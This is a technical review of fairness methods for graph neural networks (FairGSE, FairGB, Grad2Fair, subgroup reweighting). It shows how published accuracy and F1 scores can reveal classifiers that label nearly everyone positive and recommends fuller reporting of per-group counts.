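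Changing all the links makes training unstable, so FairGSE keeps a second copy of the graph that starts with the original links. Another loss term keeps each person's representation similar in both graphs. In every round, the second copy moves 0.01 percent of the way toward the learned weights. The network's predictions use this copy, which would still be about 90 percent original after 1,000 rounds, so the learned weights must affect predictions mainly through the network's parameters.

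Ye and colleagues state that neither the statistical parity gap nor the equal opportunity gap can exceed √(2 × (H_max − H)), where H_max is log₂ of the number of people plus the entropy of the group sizes. H can never exceed log₂ of the number of people, so H_max − H is at least the entropy of the group sizes. If the smaller group makes up at least 11 percent of the population, that entropy is at least half a bit and the bound is 100 points or more, so it doesn't restrict either gap.

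The evidence for FairGSE is therefore experimental. When Ye and colleagues replaced the learned link weights with random changes to the graph, the fairness gaps on Credit stayed fairly small but the false positive rate rose sharply. When they kept the learned weights but removed the term that keeps the two graphs similar, the model still improved on a standard network, but its results were less stable.

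### FairGB: mixing people and balancing gradients

Li and colleagues start from simple reweighting, which multiplies each node's loss by N / n(s, y). This is four times the inverse-frequency weight defined earlier. Their method, FairGB, combines weights with training on artificial nodes. After a warm-up with ordinary training, it repeats the following steps.

1. For each labelled person, pick a random partner. The partner has either the same label and a different sensitive attribute, or a different label and the same attribute. A setting η is the probability of the second kind and is usually one half.
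2. Create an artificial person whose features and label are a mixture of the pair's, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. The value of λ is random.
3. Mix the pair's neighbours in the same proportions, then draw a realistic number of them and link them to the new node.
4. Calculate how strongly each of the two original labels would change the network's output for the new node. Add up these gradient sizes for each subgroup.
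5. Give each subgroup a weight equal to the total for all subgroups divided by its own total, then train on the artificial nodes with these weights.

Mixing alone changes the subgroup proportions. If λ averages one half, each partner counts as half an example. The 1,000-node example then gives the following totals before weighting.

| Partners | a, positive | a, negative | b, positive | b, negative | Base rates, a and b | Positive overall |
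|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, other group | 175 | 325 | 175 | 325 | 35% and 35% | 35% |
| Same group, other label | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| Half of each | 137.5 | 212.5 | 287.5 | 362.5 | 39% and 44% | 42.5% |

The first row has the same proportions as conditional balance and the second the same as *FairBalance*. Either kind of mixing alone removes the association between label and group, but the usual combination leaves a gap of about 5 points and raises the overall share of positives. Li and colleagues still got better results with the combination than with either kind alone, which suggests that mixing helps partly by providing new training examples in every round, not only by changing the proportions.

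The weights in step 5 can differ greatly from weights based on subgroup size. With a standard loss, the gradient size for a label is twice the probability that the network gives to the other label. Suppose the gradient size averages 1.2 for the 30 positive members of group a and 0.2 for the 480 negative members of group b. The totals are 36 and 96, so the first subgroup's weight is 2.7 times the second's, compared with 16 times under inverse-frequency weights. The ratio is smaller because the first subgroup's large errors already give it a strong influence for its size.

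But the rule does not steer training toward any particular predicted-positive rate. In a logistic regression with a constant for each group, trained with these weights but without mixing, the positives push a group's constant up by the weighted sum of their errors, and the negatives push it down by the weighted sum of theirs. Each weight is inversely proportional to its subgroup's sum of errors, so the two pushes always cancel. The constant stays where the warm-up left it, though the other parameters can still change. Ratio weights and inverse-frequency weights, by contrast, move the constant toward a definite threshold.

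Li and colleagues tested mixing and gradient weights separately. AUC is in percent and the parity gap in percentage points.

| Version | Bail AUC | Bail gap | Credit AUC | Credit gap | German AUC | German gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.1 | 3.8 | 74.6 | 15.9 | 73.7 | 28.2 |
| Mixing only | 97.1 | 1.4 | 73.6 | 6.8 | 75.1 | 7.1 |
| Gradient weights only | 91.1 | 1.3 | 73.8 | 5.8 | 69.3 | 4.1 |
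| Both | 96.2 | 0.8 | 73.1 | 3.3 | 74.5 | 2.2 |

On Bail, gradient weights without mixing lowered AUC by about a point, whereas mixing alone raised it by five. Li and colleagues think the weighted network overfitted the 100 labelled nodes, which would fit the earlier evidence on memorisation. On Credit, with 4,000 labelled nodes, weights raised accuracy from 75.8 to 78.2 percent and mixing lowered it to 74.5 percent. The number of labels could plausibly explain why the results reversed, but the two graphs differ in many other ways. Varying the number of labels on one graph would be a better test.

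Gradient weights alone were not clearly better than simple weights based on subgroup size. The simple weights left parity gaps of 0.7 points on Bail, 4.6 on Credit and 4.8 on German, and did better on two of the three graphs. Most of FairGB's AUC advantage on Bail therefore comes from mixing.

The Credit results are also inconsistent. In the comparison with other methods, FairGB has a parity gap of 1.61 points and an equal opportunity gap of 0.92. In the test of its components, the full method's gaps are 3.32 and 1.49 points, although its AUC, F1 and accuracy are identical to the last digit. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even the larger gaps are smaller than those of simple oversampling (3.85 and 2.23 points), but the parity gap is only slightly smaller.

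### Artificial people with new links

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *FG-SMOTE* that creating artificial nodes can make unfairness worse. Most methods that do this try to help scarce classes and ignore differences between subgroups. Copying from a small subgroup risks overfitting its few members, and copying its links as well reproduces any imbalance in who is connected to whom.

FG-SMOTE removes information about subgroup membership from the network's representations of people. It then generates artificial people from these representations and uses a separate model, designed to be fair, to predict their links. On three real graphs, it was fairer than existing methods and predicted about as well.

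FairGB takes an artificial person's links from two real people. If most links run within groups, a mixture of two people from the same group will also have mostly same-group neighbours. Predicting new links could avoid this, but mistakes in those links would affect the scores of real people.

### Weights when nobody's group is known

Privacy rules may prevent a developer from collecting sensitive attributes. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, therefore choose weights from the network's mistakes. They first train a network normally for 50 or 100 rounds, then continue with only the half of the training nodes about which it is most confident. This is meant to exaggerate its biases. Next, they find the training nodes that this network misclassifies and measure how sensitive the loss on each one is to the node's features. They rescale this gradient size to a value k between 0 and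 1, and train a new network with the weights

1 + λ × k for misclassified nodes, and 1 for all others

where λ sets the strength of the correction and ranges from 1 to 20 in their main experiments.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the weights narrow the difference in average loss between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, but only under strong assumptions. The confident predictions must be overwhelmingly for the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group must consist mostly of misclassified nodes with large gradients, so that it gets much larger weights on average. Training with the weights must also reduce the disadvantaged group's loss faster than the advantaged group's, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Even when these assumptions hold, a smaller difference in loss does not guarantee a smaller gap in predicted-positive rates.

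The bell-curve version of the 1,000-node example violates the second assumption. A classifier that doesn't use the sensitive attribute misclassifies about 12 percent of group a and 16 percent of group b, even though group a has the lower base rate. If every misclassified node had a weight of 6, the weighted base rates would be 21 percent in group a and 50 percent in group b. The gap between the groups would grow from 25 to 29 percentage points, and the overall share of positives would rise from 35 to 45 percent.

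Zhu and colleagues' evidence for a link between gradients and groups is mixed. On seven synthetic graphs, the difference between the two groups' average gradients among misclassified nodes correlated with the parity gap at 0.93. On German, the two groups' gradients hardly overlapped. But on Pokec-z they overlapped completely, so gradients could not show which group a user belonged to. Exaggerating the network's biases changed this only marginally. With one type of network, the difference between the groups' average gradients rose from 0.000024 to 0.000029.

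The exaggeration stage may not be useful. In most cases, removing it made the results fairer, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of their reported results for Credit and Pokec-n. The weights do matter, since without them the gaps were about as large as an ordinary network's. Giving gradient-based weights to all nodes, instead of only the misclassified ones, did not reliably help and sometimes increased bias.

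The method still reduced gaps on real graphs. With a standard network on Credit, the average parity gap over five runs fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points and accuracy rose from 73.8 to 75.0 percent. However, the standard deviation of the new gap was 4.6 points, so a single run could easily have a gap close to zero or close to 10 points. A developer who does not know anyone's group could not tell which had happened, or choose the λ that gives the smallest gap.

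## Positive-prediction rates behind published fairness scores on graphs

Papers on fair graph neural networks usually report accuracy, F1, AUC and the two fairness gaps. They rarely report how many people the classifier labels positive, although a method can change this number a great deal while the gaps stay small. Readers can calculate the number from accuracy, F1 and the base rate of the test set.

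### Plain weights against specialised methods

Li and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, a standard graph neural network, ten times on each of the German, Bail and Credit graphs. They compared the plain network with a version that weights the four subgroups by inverse frequency, and with FairGB, their own method, which mixes data from pairs of people and balances gradients. The table shows average scores in percent and gaps in percentage points.

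| Graph | Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | No weights | 71.8 | 81.0 | 73.8 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| German | Inverse-frequency weights | 70.4 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| German | FairGB | 70.8 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Bail | No weights | 88.6 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Bail | Inverse-frequency weights | 87.2 | 82.7 | 91.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
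| Bail | FairGB | 92.6 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Credit | No weights | 75.8 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| Credit | Inverse-frequency weights | 75.2 | 83.4 | 73.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Credit | FairGB | 79.4 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Plain weights reduced the parity gap by 71 to 83 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. They also left a smaller parity gap than four specialised methods on all three graphs. Those methods are FairGNN, which trains the network against a second model that predicts people's groups; EDITS, which changes features and links before training; NIFTY, which flips the sensitive attribute and trains the network to give similar results; and CAF, which makes similar comparisons using real people from the training data. On German, the four methods had parity gaps of 6.6 to 8.4 points. On Bail, NIFTY's gap of 5.7 points was larger than the plain network's.

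The lead over the specialised methods is more certain on some datasets than on others. On German, the parity gap averaged 4.8 points with weights and 7.7 with FairGNN, but the standard deviations across runs were 4.5 and 8.1 points, so the difference could be chance. On Bail, the runs varied much less, and the advantage over FairGNN (0.7 against 1.9 points) is clearer. When Li and colleagues ranked ten methods on all five scores, plain weights averaged a rank of 4.60 and CAF 4.67, practically a tie.

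Still, a few lines of code did about as well as methods that need extra networks or loss terms. The scores do not show whether the number of positive predictions rose, fell, or stayed the same as the gaps shrank.

### Recovering the missing rate

Let TP, FP and FN be the shares of all test nodes that are true positives, false positives and false negatives. Then

1 − accuracy = FP + FN

1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

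Dividing the first line by the second leaves 2TP + FP + FN. This is the sum of TP + FP, the overall predicted-positive rate, and TP + FN, the base rate. Therefore

predicted-positive rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) − base rate.

The same three numbers also give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [½ × (1 − accuracy) × (1 + 1 / (1 − F1)) − base rate] / (1 − base rate)

Both formulas are exact for a single run but only approximate for the averages over several runs that papers publish, because the ratio of two averages generally differs from the average of the ratios. Ye and colleagues report false positive rates alongside accuracy and F1, so the size of this error can be checked. The next table applies the formulas to their results on Credit, with a base rate of 78 percent. GCN is another standard graph neural network, used here without any fairness method.

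| Method | Parity gap | False positive rate, reported | False positive rate, from formula | Predicted-positive rate, from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 14.6 points | 46.0% | 45.0% | 74% |
| FairGSE | 5.1 points | 41.5% | 41.0% | 71% |
| EDITS | 11.5 points | 42.7% | 38.3% | 68% |
| DAB-GNN | 1.6 points | 78.4% | 73.7% | 87% |
| FairGP | 0.7 points | 84.7% | 84.1% | 93% |
| FairSIN | 0.5 points | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
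| FairINV | 4.9 points | 70.9% | −16.3% | 28% |

Four of the seven estimates are within about a point of the reported value, and two are off by between four and five points. The seventh, for FairINV, is impossible. FairINV's accuracy and F1 had standard deviations of 19 and 30 points, so the runs must have produced very different classifiers, and the formula can fail when applied to scores averaged over such runs. In an extreme case, if one run labels everyone positive and another labels everyone negative, the true average predicted-positive rate is 50 percent, but the formula gives 11 percent.

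A wrong base rate is the other source of error. Ye and colleagues give 51 percent as the share of positives in the Pokec-n graph. With that base rate, the formula gives false positive rates for FairINV and DAB-GNN that are about four points too low, although both methods had fairly steady results on this graph. Solving the formula for the base rate instead gives 48.3 percent for both methods, so the share of positives was probably slightly lower among the test users than in the whole graph.

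An error in a graph's base rate shifts every predicted-positive rate on that graph by the same amount in the opposite direction, so it does not affect differences between methods, as long as they share a test set.

### Fair methods that label nearly everyone positive

FairSIN has the smallest parity gap in the Credit comparison and an equal opportunity gap of 0.4 points because it labels nearly everyone positive, including 99.8 percent of the true negatives. FairVGNN, which Ye and colleagues also tested, has a false positive rate of 90.7 percent and a parity gap of 3.1 points. The plain GCN has a much larger parity gap but labels fewer than half of the true negatives positive.

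None of these methods reweights training examples. FairSIN adds information about neighbours from the other group, FairVGNN masks features that reveal group membership, and FairGP splits the graph into parts for a different kind of network. DAB-GNN separates and then reduces several sources of bias in people's representations. Their false positive rates are therefore not evidence about subgroup weights, but they show that a small fairness gap can mean very little.

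The tendency to label nearly everyone positive seems to depend on how common the positive label is. On Pokec-n, where the labels are nearly balanced, FairSIN's false positive rate was 23.9 percent, slightly below the plain network's 27.1 percent. Labeling everyone positive there is right only about half the time, compared with 69.7 percent for the plain network. On Credit, labeling everyone positive is right 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than the plain network. Training for high accuracy and a small fairness gap therefore does little to prevent a network from doing so on Credit.

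Readers can often tell from accuracy and F1 that a classifier labels every node positive. In that case, accuracy equals the base rate b and F1 equals 2b / (1 + b), or about 78 and 88 percent on Credit. FairSIN scored 77.88 and 87.56 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points on both measures.

FairSIN's AUC was 72.0 percent, only two points below the plain network's. Its scores still help distinguish positives from negatives, but almost all of them are above the cut-off. A higher cut-off would make the classifier more useful, but would probably also widen the parity gap.

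Ye and colleagues' FairGSE reweights links rather than examples. It had the lowest false positive rate on Credit and a parity gap about a third as large as the plain network's. The headline 39 percent cut in false positive rates matches the comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n, where FairVGNN had the second-smallest parity gap and a false positive rate of 30.4 percent, against FairGSE's 18.5 percent. FairGP's rate on the same graph was 19.0 percent, so FairGSE's was only about 3 percent lower.

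### Estimated rates under plain weights

Li and colleagues do not report predicted-positive rates or false positive rates, so the following estimates come from their averaged accuracy and F1 scores, with base rates of 70 percent for German and 78 percent for Credit. Oversampling repeats people from the smaller subgroups.

| Estimated rate | No weights | Inverse-frequency weights | Oversampling | FairGB |
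|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, labelled positive | 79% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| German, false positive rate | 62% | 83% | 95% | 95% |
| Credit, labelled positive | 73% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| Credit, false positive rate | 43% | 42% | 55% | 66% |

On the German dataset, weighting seems to have increased the number of people labeled "good risk" by about 112 per 1,000. About 50 of them were good risks and 63 were bad ones (the sum differs because of rounding). Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points because the additional correct labels nearly offset the additional wrong ones.

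The dataset's cost table counts an accepted bad client five times as heavily as a rejected good one. Under it, the estimated cost per 1,000 applicants rises from about 1,020 units for the plain network to 1,290 with weights and 1,430 with FairGB. Rejecting every applicant would cost 700, so even the plain network is a poor lending policy by this measure, and the fairer versions are worse.

FairGB has an accuracy of 70.8 percent and an F1 of 82.6 percent on German, very close to the 70 and 82.4 percent that a classifier would get by predicting that everyone is a good risk. With so few people predicted to be bad risks, the parity gap cannot be large. If the smaller group makes up 30 percent of the test set and 2 percent of all people are predicted to be bad risks, the gap is at most 2 / 0.3, or about 7 points, reached when all of those people are in the smaller group.

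It therefore helps to compare the gap with the share of people labelled negative. On German, the gap is about 1.3 times that share without weights, about half of it with plain weights, and about equal to it with FairGB. By this measure, plain weights did better than FairGB. But the ratio for FairGB is uncertain, because a base rate one point lower would nearly halve the estimated share of negative labels. The result for plain weights is more reliable, and suggests that they did more than push both groups' positive-prediction rates toward 100 percent.

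On Credit, plain weights reduced the gap by 11 points with almost no change in the overall rate. FairGB raised the rate by 14 points and oversampling by 9.

FairGB scored higher than the plain network on accuracy and F1 on Credit at least partly because it labelled more people positive in a test set where most people are positive. Its AUC was 1.5 points lower, so it ranked people slightly less well. Li and colleagues suggest that balanced training may have helped the worst-off subgroup or made the model generalise better, but the change in the positive rate is a simpler explanation for the higher scores.

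No published base rate is available for Bail, only an estimate of 34 to 40 percent from test scores, but the change between methods can be calculated without one. Weighting raised the predicted-positive rate by about 4.5 points, or 45 more people per 1,000, of whom about 15 were true positives and 30 false positives. If a positive prediction means likely reoffending, as seems probable, the smaller fairness gap came with about 30 more people per 1,000 wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. FairGB raised the rate by 5.4 points, but about 47 of its 54 additional positives per 1,000 were correct, which fits its much higher AUC on this graph.

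### Why the German result does not fit the threshold theory

In theory, inverse-frequency weights set each group's threshold at its base rate. About 70 percent of people in the German dataset are positives, so the thresholds should rise well above one half and fewer people should be labelled positive. The part of the shift shared by all groups is ln(30/70), or −0.85 in log-odds. However, the estimated predicted-positive rate rose from 79 to 90 percent.

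The training set may have had equal numbers of good and bad clients, which would change the prediction. The common shift would then be zero, and the weights would mostly move the groups toward each other. But the unweighted network should then underestimate people's chances of being good risks and label fewer than 70 percent of them positive, rather than 79 percent.

Neither assumption about the training data explains the results on all three graphs. On Credit, the rate barely moved, which looks like the balanced case, since the graph's natural mix of labels would produce a shift of −1.27. On Bail, the rate rose, as the theory predicts if positives were a minority in training.

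Errors in the estimates probably don't explain the whole difference. Judging by the spread of accuracy and F1 across the ten runs, chance could move each German estimate by three or four points, but the difference is 11 points. The base rate of the test set doesn't affect the difference.

The German network may not produce realistic probabilities. If it fits its training labels almost perfectly, the weights can lose much of their influence on the thresholds. This could explain the lack of a shift, but not a shift in the wrong direction.

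Message passing may add to the instability. Clients in German have about 44 links on average, and combining so many neighbours can make the clients' scores very similar. If most scores lie close to the cut-off, a small change in the network's constant term can relabel a large share of the clients. The AUC fell by only two points when Li and colleagues added weights, which suggests that the order of the scores changed much less than their position relative to the cut-off.

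The choice of settings is another possible cause. Li and colleagues took settings from published code or searched for them, but did not state which score they used to select them in the search. If they selected for high F1 and small gaps, the search would favour networks that label nearly everyone good. Such a network has a higher F1 on German than the plain one (82.4 against 81.0 percent) and gaps of zero.

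These explanations are easy to test. Someone with the trained networks could plot the scores of both groups and check how many lie near the cut-off. They could also repeat the search for settings using balanced accuracy as the selection metric, which gives an all-positive classifier only 50 percent, to see whether the original metric raised the positive rate.

### A comparison from 2026 that includes reweighting

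*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on five datasets: basketball players, smaller samples of the two Pokec graphs, German and COMPAS. One model uses ratio weights and works on tables of features, without links between people. The paper's own methods change how information spreads through the graph so that differences between groups shrink.

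They combined accuracy and the parity gap into one number:

distance to the ideal point = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (parity gap)²]

The reweighted model had the lowest average distance, 30.5 percent, just ahead of the best graph method at 30.7 percent. Its average accuracy was 70.3 percent and its average gap 5.2 points. Both distances have standard deviations above 4 points, so their order means little, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say that the error bars rule out a claim to the best performance. But the result supports the earlier finding that simple weights can compete with specialised graph methods, here with a model that doesn't use the graph.

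The reported German test scores come from a single final run, so the formulas recover exact counts instead of estimates. The test set had 250 people, 178 of them good risks. The sensitive attribute was age, not sex. XGBoost, in the next table, is a common method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Good risks labelled good (of 178) | Bad risks labelled good (of 72) | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
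| Reweighting | 155 | 35 | 9.2 points |
| XGBoost | 155 | 34 | 11.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 178 | 72 | 0 |
| FairGNN | 178 | 72 | 0 |
| NIFTY | 178 | 72 | 0 |
| GraphSAGE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reweighted model and XGBoost differ by one person in the number they label good. Only about 15 percent of the clients belong to the younger group, so relabelling one of its members in the test set would change the gap by two to three points. The reweighted model's 2.4-point advantage is therefore no evidence of an effect on this dataset.

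The models with a gap of zero gave everyone the same label. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues write that most models "collapse to the mode", which means predicting the most common label for everyone. GraphSAGE instead predicted that everyone was a bad risk, and its accuracy was 28.8 percent. Logistic regression had an AUC of 77.1 percent, so its scores separated good and bad risks fairly well, but the cut-off still gave everyone the same label.

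These collapsed models also distort the averages. FairGNN and reweighting both have an average parity gap of 5.2 points over the five datasets, but FairGNN's average includes a zero from German, where it gave every client the same prediction. Without German, the average gap is 6.5 points for FairGNN and 4.2 for reweighting.

On the Pokec-n sample, the overall predicted-positive rate was far below the base rate. About 44.5 percent of the users there have positive labels, but the reweighted model's accuracy and F1 imply that it labelled only about 26 percent positive and found fewer than half of the true positives. XGBoost labelled about 34 percent positive. The reweighted model's parity gap was 0.3 points, which would look excellent on its own.

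It is hard to say how much of that low rate comes from the weights. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues do not name the classifier behind their reweighted model. They state that they trained all models with label reweighting, a correction for scarce labels, so the comparison has no unweighted version of the same classifier.

The evidence for a smaller gap is better on COMPAS, where the test set has about 1,500 people and changing one label would barely affect the results. The reweighted model had an accuracy of 69.0 percent and a gap of 11.3 points, compared with 63.6 percent and 20.3 points for XGBoost.

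### What a study should report

A classifier's predicted-positive rate cannot be calculated from its accuracy and parity gap alone. The rate equals the base rate plus the share of nodes that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives, so it can differ from the base rate by as much as the total error rate. Kariotakis and Konar report an accuracy of 80.8 percent and a parity gap of 0.4 points for FairProp on Credit. With a base rate of 78 percent, the predicted-positive rate could be anywhere from 59 to 97 percent. The range is wider on Bail, where FairProp's accuracy is 66.8 percent.

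There is no particular reason to expect FairProp to label every node positive, because it moves each group's average representation to the overall average without changing that overall average. But the final labels also depend on the cut-off and the distribution of scores, so the effect on the positive rate still has to be measured.

The most useful addition would be four counts for each group in every run: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Accuracy, F1, both fairness gaps, base rates and all error rates can be calculated from these eight counts. Readers could also use them to catch mistakes. For example, the German results of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include an equal odds gap of 6.4 points for models that label everyone positive, but the gap should be zero because such models have true and false positive rates of 100% in both groups.

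These calculations should be done for each run before averaging. As the FairINV example shows, averaged accuracy and F1 can imply rates that no classifier could have. Per-run results would also show whether a moderate average combines runs that label everyone positive with runs that do not.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow part of this advice in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, which benchmarks twelve graph methods. They made some classes ten times rarer than the largest class in training and reported recall, the share of a class that the model finds, separately for common and rare classes. On two networks of scientific papers, methods that use only links found almost no members of the rare classes but did much better on the common ones, so overall accuracy would have hidden much of the failure.

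Guo and colleagues also keep the sign of the differences between groups. They subtract the accuracy for nodes with few links from the accuracy for nodes with many, so a positive number means that well-connected nodes are classified more accurately. Signed differences would be just as useful for sex, race or age, because an absolute gap of 5 points looks the same whether the method has reduced a disadvantage or reversed it.

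A study of reweighting also needs some information about its setup:

- the number of training examples in each subgroup, because the weights and the expected thresholds depend on it
- the base rate of each group in the test set
- the meaning of a positive label, and whether it benefits the person who receives it
- the score used to choose settings and to decide when to stop training
- results for the same classifier without weights, and with class-only and ratio weights

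The last item would separate the effect of balancing the labels from the effect of removing the association between label and group.

Methods should also be compared at the same overall predicted-positive rate. On German, for example, a researcher could use validation data to set each network's cut-off so that it labels 70 percent of people good. The parity gaps would then no longer depend on how close each network is to approving everyone. FairGB, oversampling and plain weights might rank differently, and the false positive rates would show which network picks the better 70 percent.
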